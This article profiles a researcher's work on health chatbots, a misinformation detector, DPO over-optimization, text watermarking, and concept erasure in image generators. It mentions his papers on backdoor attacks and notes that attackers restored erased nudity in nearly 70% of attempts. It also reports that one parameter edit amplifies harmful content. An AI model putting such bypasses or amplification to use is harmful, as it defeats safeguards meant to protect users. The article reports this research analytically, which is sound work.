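In its application, the team also promised to measure how often the chatbot misses a disease, how much farmers reduce their antibiotic use and how well the platform predicts outbreaks. The charity's summary gives no figures for any of these. The rate of missed diseases is especially important for safety, since a farmer who is wrongly told an animal is healthy may let an infection spread. The charity says all four of its winning teams still need more funding, technical infrastructure and government partners.

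In *Working together for OneHealth* (May 2026), Lieberman reported that the Trinity Challenge had also connected Farm2Vet with her project at the University of Notre Dame. She is concerned that poor-quality antibiotics, as well as overuse, can contribute to resistance.

### A chatbot for gynaecological care

Doan's role is clearer in a project funded by the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges programme. Grand Challenges' *Generative AI Technologies for Gynecological Healthcare in Vietnam* names him first, with Helen Meng, Viet Anh Nguyen and others in Hong Kong as partners. The Hanoi Obstetrics and Gynecology Hospital is also taking part.

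The team planned a chatbot to give women and LGBT+ people in Vietnam medical information and psychological support. Cost, stigma and misinformation keep many of them from seeking care, especially in remote areas. The system would combine a scientific database, a language model, a generated voice and software that estimates the user's emotional state, and it would have to work with limited computing resources. The team planned to study conversations between patients and clinicians before designing the first version. The chatbot is meant to respond with empathy, because people who feel ashamed may otherwise leave out symptoms.

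This description covers only plans and omits the size of the grant and any results, so readers can't tell whether patients have used the chatbot or how accurate its advice is. Accuracy would matter more here than in most chatbots, because a sympathetic system can make wrong medical advice more persuasive. Doan attended a meeting of Grand Challenges AI projects in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025.

### Health misinformation

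Heng Ji and Doan are the principal investigators of a third project, proposed in the VinUni-Illinois Smart Health Center's *Autonomous and Knowledge-guided Health Misinformation Defender Platform*. The platform would read news articles and social media posts in several languages and pick out false health claims for officials to answer, giving priority to claims spread with malicious intent. One example in the proposal is ivermectin, a horse medicine that ran short when people started taking it for COVID-19.

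The proposed system would work roughly as follows:

1. It extracts people, things and claims from text, images, audio and video, and checks whether they agree with one another. A photograph may not match its caption, for instance.
2. It asks a language model a series of questions, such as what a post claims and then who made the claim. This would let it handle new topics with few or no training examples.
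3. It searches for evidence in other languages, since most fact-checking data is in English and there is little in Vietnamese.
4. It compares the claim with knowledge drawn from scientific papers and anonymised hospital records.

Using hospital records is the most questionable step. The argument for it is that in a new epidemic the records exist before the studies do, but a record that a patient took a drug and recovered doesn't show that the drug worked. Many false health claims come from assuming that it does. Detecting malicious intent is also much harder than detecting a false statement, because people often share false claims that they believe.

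The team planned to recruit five PhD students and a postdoctoral researcher, starting in the 2023 academic year, with supervisors at both universities. VinUniversity would handle the transfer between English and Vietnamese, Illinois the rapid adaptation to new topics, and they would share the rest. The budget included a $20,000 fund for equipment, data and travel, a small sum for a system of this size, and the team hoped to win outside grants later.

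If VinUniversity's first PhD student arrived only in autumn 2025, any students who started on time must have enrolled elsewhere, most likely at Illinois. The proposal reports one early result, that a question-answering model identified who was behind a claim better than other methods did, but gives no figures. None of the 26 papers that Doan selected for his homepage is about health misinformation.

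## What does his group study, and what has he said about AI safety?

Doan's group began with image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, and has increasingly turned to generative models, which produce text or pictures. None of the eight papers that ML Anthology lists from 2022 to 2024 is about a generative model, but four of the nine from 2025 and 2026 are. The group was already working on generative models in 2024, however. In July, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2024) described a watermark for generated text in *Less is More*. The same year, the group released MetaLLM, a system that saves money by sending each question to whichever of several language models is likely to answer well enough for its price.

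Doan continued the work on backdoors he had begun at Baidu, co-writing at least six papers on the subject between 2023 and 2026. Most of them describe attacks.

The main defence from this period is in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, which Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. It is meant to stop attackers who can't see inside a model but can send it images and see its answers. They repeatedly change an image slightly and check the answer, looking for a small change that produces a wrong label. The defence adds random noise to the model's hidden features, the numbers it computes between input and answer, so each answer is a less reliable guide to the next change. In tests on CIFAR-10, sending the same image five or ten times and averaging the answers weakened its protection, though the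 defence still did better than other randomised defences. The noise also somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

### Preference training without the drift

Developers usually make a language model helpful in two stages. They first train it on good example answers, which produces the reference model. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and train the model towards the preferred kind. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict these preferences and scores new answers that the language model writes during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither the second model nor the new answers. It trains on the recorded pairs alone:

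loss = −log σ(β × [log r(preferred) − log r(rejected)])

Here r is the probability that the model gives an answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. With β at 0.1, if the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

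However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss is again 0.63, although the model now gives both answers less often. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may be ones that nobody has rated. This is one way a model can drift from the reference and get worse as training continues, which researchers call over-optimization.

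Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), with Doan as last author, studied this problem in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. DPO penalizes drift, but the penalty works properly only on answers written by the model in its current state. The recorded answers come from the reference model, so the penalty is accurate at the start and becomes less accurate as the model moves away from the reference. Writing and rating new answers throughout training would solve this, but it would take a lot of computation.

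Their cheaper solution is to multiply the loss for each pair by an importance weight:

w = min(r(preferred) × r(rejected), ε)

The published equation has "max" instead of "min", but the text describes ε as an upper limit, so "min" must be meant. The weight makes old answers stand in for new ones by counting a pair more if the current model would be likely to write it. DPO treats the two examples above identically, but the weight separates them. In the first, it is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the pair counts fully. In the second, it is 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625, so the pair counts only a sixteenth as much.

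The cap is necessary because r is a product over every token (a word or part of one) in an answer. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times more likely, and without the cap a few such pairs would dominate training. A cap of about 2.7 worked best in the tests.

The researchers prove that, without the cap, the weighted loss on old answers equals the loss on new ones on average, provided both models can produce the same answers. The cap adds stability but removes this guarantee. In practice, r mostly fell during training, so the model learned less and less from the old pairs, which the researchers compare to stopping training early. This effect may account for much of the benefit, since weighting old pairs doesn't provide ratings for unrated answers.

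They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. In the first test, the model summarised Reddit posts, and a separate reward model both supplied the preferences and scored the results. With β at only 0.01, DPO and most of its corrected versions performed best after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse. The weighted version kept improving or held steady. Of the other methods, only χPO, which has a stronger penalty for drift, avoided the decline.

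The second test covered general conversation and instructions. The percentages are win rates against a comparison answer, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Method | Dialogue, judged by reward model | Dialogue, judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
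| DPO with importance weights | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

The weights improved on plain DPO everywhere, but only by about three points on dialogue and very little on MT-Bench. The rankings also depended on the judge, with DPO with a length penalty coming second by the reward model's scores and last by GPT-4's. No people judged the answers, and the experiments used only one small model. The evidence that the method prevents a decline is stronger than the evidence that it improves a well-tuned model.

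### Watermarking only some of the words

A common watermark for generated text uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then favours green words, or uses only those. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can count the green words and find far more than chance would produce. The text gets worse, though, because the best next word is often red.

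Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) reduce the damage in *SpARK* by watermarking only some positions, which the detector can find again. One version works as follows:

1. The model writes normally until it finishes a word of a chosen type, such as a verb.
2. The key selects a green list containing 5% of the available vocabulary, and the model has to take its next word from this list.
3. The model goes back to writing normally until the next verb.
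4. To check a text, the detector finds the verbs and counts how many of the words after them are green.

The watermark goes on the word after each verb because replacing the verb itself might put a noun in its place, and the detector would then check the wrong words. In a text with 40 verbs, about two of the words that follow them would be green by chance, compared with nearly all 40 if the text were watermarked. The detector counts only these words.

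The 2024 version of the study tested only this method, against four older watermarks. For the final version, the researchers added a second language model, two stronger competing watermarks and another method of their own, SpARK-R. SpARK-R chooses positions with a secret function instead of grammar, and draws about one token in six from a green list of 10% of the vocabulary. These are the results for Llama 2, an older model from Meta. Quality loss is the drop in ROUGE-L, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference answer.

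| Watermark | Quality lost, answering questions | Quality lost, summarising | Texts detected after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (green words only) | 22% | 29% | 53% |
| SelfHash | 41% | 47% | 75% |
| SWEET | 13% | 23% | 69% |
| SpARK, after verbs | 13% | 11% | 54% |
| SpARK, after determiners | 11% | 11% | 74% |
| SpARK-R | 16% | 19% | 72% |

SpARK does best on summaries and is about level with SWEET on questions. SWEET, one of the two rival methods added later, watermarks only the places where the model has a real choice of words. SpARK's results for determiners, such as "the" and "this", are the most impressive, because the text is good and its resistance to paraphrasing is almost the best.

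All the SpARK versions detected at least 99.8% of unaltered watermarked texts from Llama 2, but they wrongly flagged up to 2% of texts without a watermark, while SWEET flagged none. False alarms matter a lot when watermarks are used to catch cheating on assignments, which Hoang and colleagues mention as a reason for watermarking. At a rate of 1%, a university checking 5,000 honest essays would accuse 50 students. A stricter threshold would presumably reduce this number, but it would also let more paraphrased texts through.

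The researchers acknowledge that very short answers may not contain enough suitable words for SpARK to work. Watermarks of this kind also don't help against someone who uses a model without one.

### What makes an image generator draw a parachute

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a written prompt. It contains hundreds of millions of learned numbers, called parameters. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) asked which parameters lead a model to produce a particular object or style, and whether any suppress that object or style.

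The obvious test is to set some parameters to zero and see what changes, but this would take far too many trials. Earlier researchers had needed 100,000 to explain one prediction of an image classifier, and diffusion models are much slower. The new method estimates the effect instead:

score of a parameter = w × ∂J/∂w

Here w is the parameter's value, J measures how well the model generates the concept, and ∂J/∂w is how fast J changes when w changes slightly. If w is 0.5 and ∂J/∂w is 0.2, removing the parameter should lower J by about 0.1. A negative score means removing the parameter should make the concept more likely to appear. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all the parameters. The researchers removed small random sets of parameters 1,000 times, and the estimates matched the real changes well.

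They then edited Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator. To erase an object, they removed the roughly 0.1% of parameters with the highest scores. A separate classifier recognised a parachute in 96% of the pictures meant to show one before the edit, and in 2% afterwards. For each of the ten objects they tried, the figure after erasing was 4.4% or lower.

The researchers conclude that knowledge of a concept is stored in a small number of parameters and that removing them has no significant effect on other concepts. The second claim is overstated, because recognition of the other nine objects fell by between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on which object they erased. RECE, a rival method that changes how the model processes the prompt, erased parachutes completely without any such loss. Some parameters evidently serve several concepts, as the researchers themselves suggest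 for painters with similar styles, such as Rembrandt and Caravaggio.

The method did better at removing nudity. On 4,702 prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, a detector found 798 instances of exposed body parts in the original model's output and 43 after the edit, the fewest of the five erasing methods compared. Pictures from ordinary prompts did not get worse. But attackers with full access to the edited model could still write prompts that brought nudity back in nearly 70% of attempts, so the edit is not enough for a model that anyone can download.

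More surprisingly, removing parameters with negative scores raised the share of recognisable chainsaws from 69% to 98%, and of cassette players, which the model draws badly, from 7% to 28%. The share for other objects fell by at most about four percentage points. The model had apparently learned more about chainsaws and cassette players than its pictures showed. The same edit increased nudity from 798 instances to 991, and the researchers warn that a malicious user could strengthen harmful content this way.

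### Can a language model discover an equation?

Doan's work with his former adviser, Chandan Reddy, measures what language models can do. A language model may seem good at finding formulas that explain scientific data when it has only remembered them from a textbook. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems, to make it harder to rely on recall. In 111 of them, a known physics equation is rearranged to give a different quantity, just as one could rearrange the formula for kinetic energy to give speed. The other 128 add an invented but plausible term to a familiar equation from chemistry, biology, physics or materials science.

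At launch, the best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. The invented problems were harder. The best score in any one field was 28.1%, in materials science, and the best system across all four fields solved about 14%.

Xia, Zhu and Yan (2026) have since reached 55.8% on the invented problems with FunctionEvolve, a search system that uses Claude Opus 4.6. The score is 82.9% if a problem counts as solved when any of 50 answers is correct. The fair comparison is with the 14%, not the 31.5%, though it is rough because the marking methods differ. Weaker models are still far behind. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (October 2026), which used openly available models, reached 12.7% at best. On the rearranged equations, *InsightSR* (2026) reports 80.2%, but this counts any formula that fits the numbers closely, even if its form is wrong.

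A high score also doesn't prove that a model used scientific knowledge. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) replaced the language model with a fixed list of common building blocks, such as powers, sines and exponentials, and a search that had no information about what the variables meant. This method found the right form for 19.8% of the invented problems, compared with 7.75% for the best earlier system in their comparison. This is a serious criticism, because the benchmark is meant to show how well language models combine scientific knowledge with data. Yao and colleagues accept that the benchmark prevents models from just recalling whole formulas.

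### Public statements on AI

Doan has co-organised two workshops related to AI safety. The organisers of the first, at NeurIPS in 2023, described backdoors as a threat that also has good uses. For example, a company can plant a secret response in its own model and later check whether a suspected copy gives the same response. The second, at ICML in 2025, was about training data in generative models, and its organisers linked the safety of these models to the data they learn from. These are joint statements, so they don't show how much weight Doan himself gives each point.

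The same is true of the warnings in his papers, which are about people misusing existing systems to produce fake news, cheat, make explicit images and copy artistic styles. The remedies are technical ones, such as watermarks and edits to a model.

His own talks are on more practical topics. At an April 2025 workshop on machine learning for science, he spoke about machine learning with few resources and its opportunities in low- and middle-income countries. In November 2025, he gave a talk at National Taiwan University on language models and novel problems, according to his homepage.

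In the papers on preference training, watermarking, image generators and equation discovery, Doan and his co-authors take no position on catastrophic risk from AI, regulation or slowing AI development. Technical papers rarely cover these questions, so the omission is not evidence of his views. He may have discussed them in talks or interviews, since several Vietnamese newspapers have covered his work.
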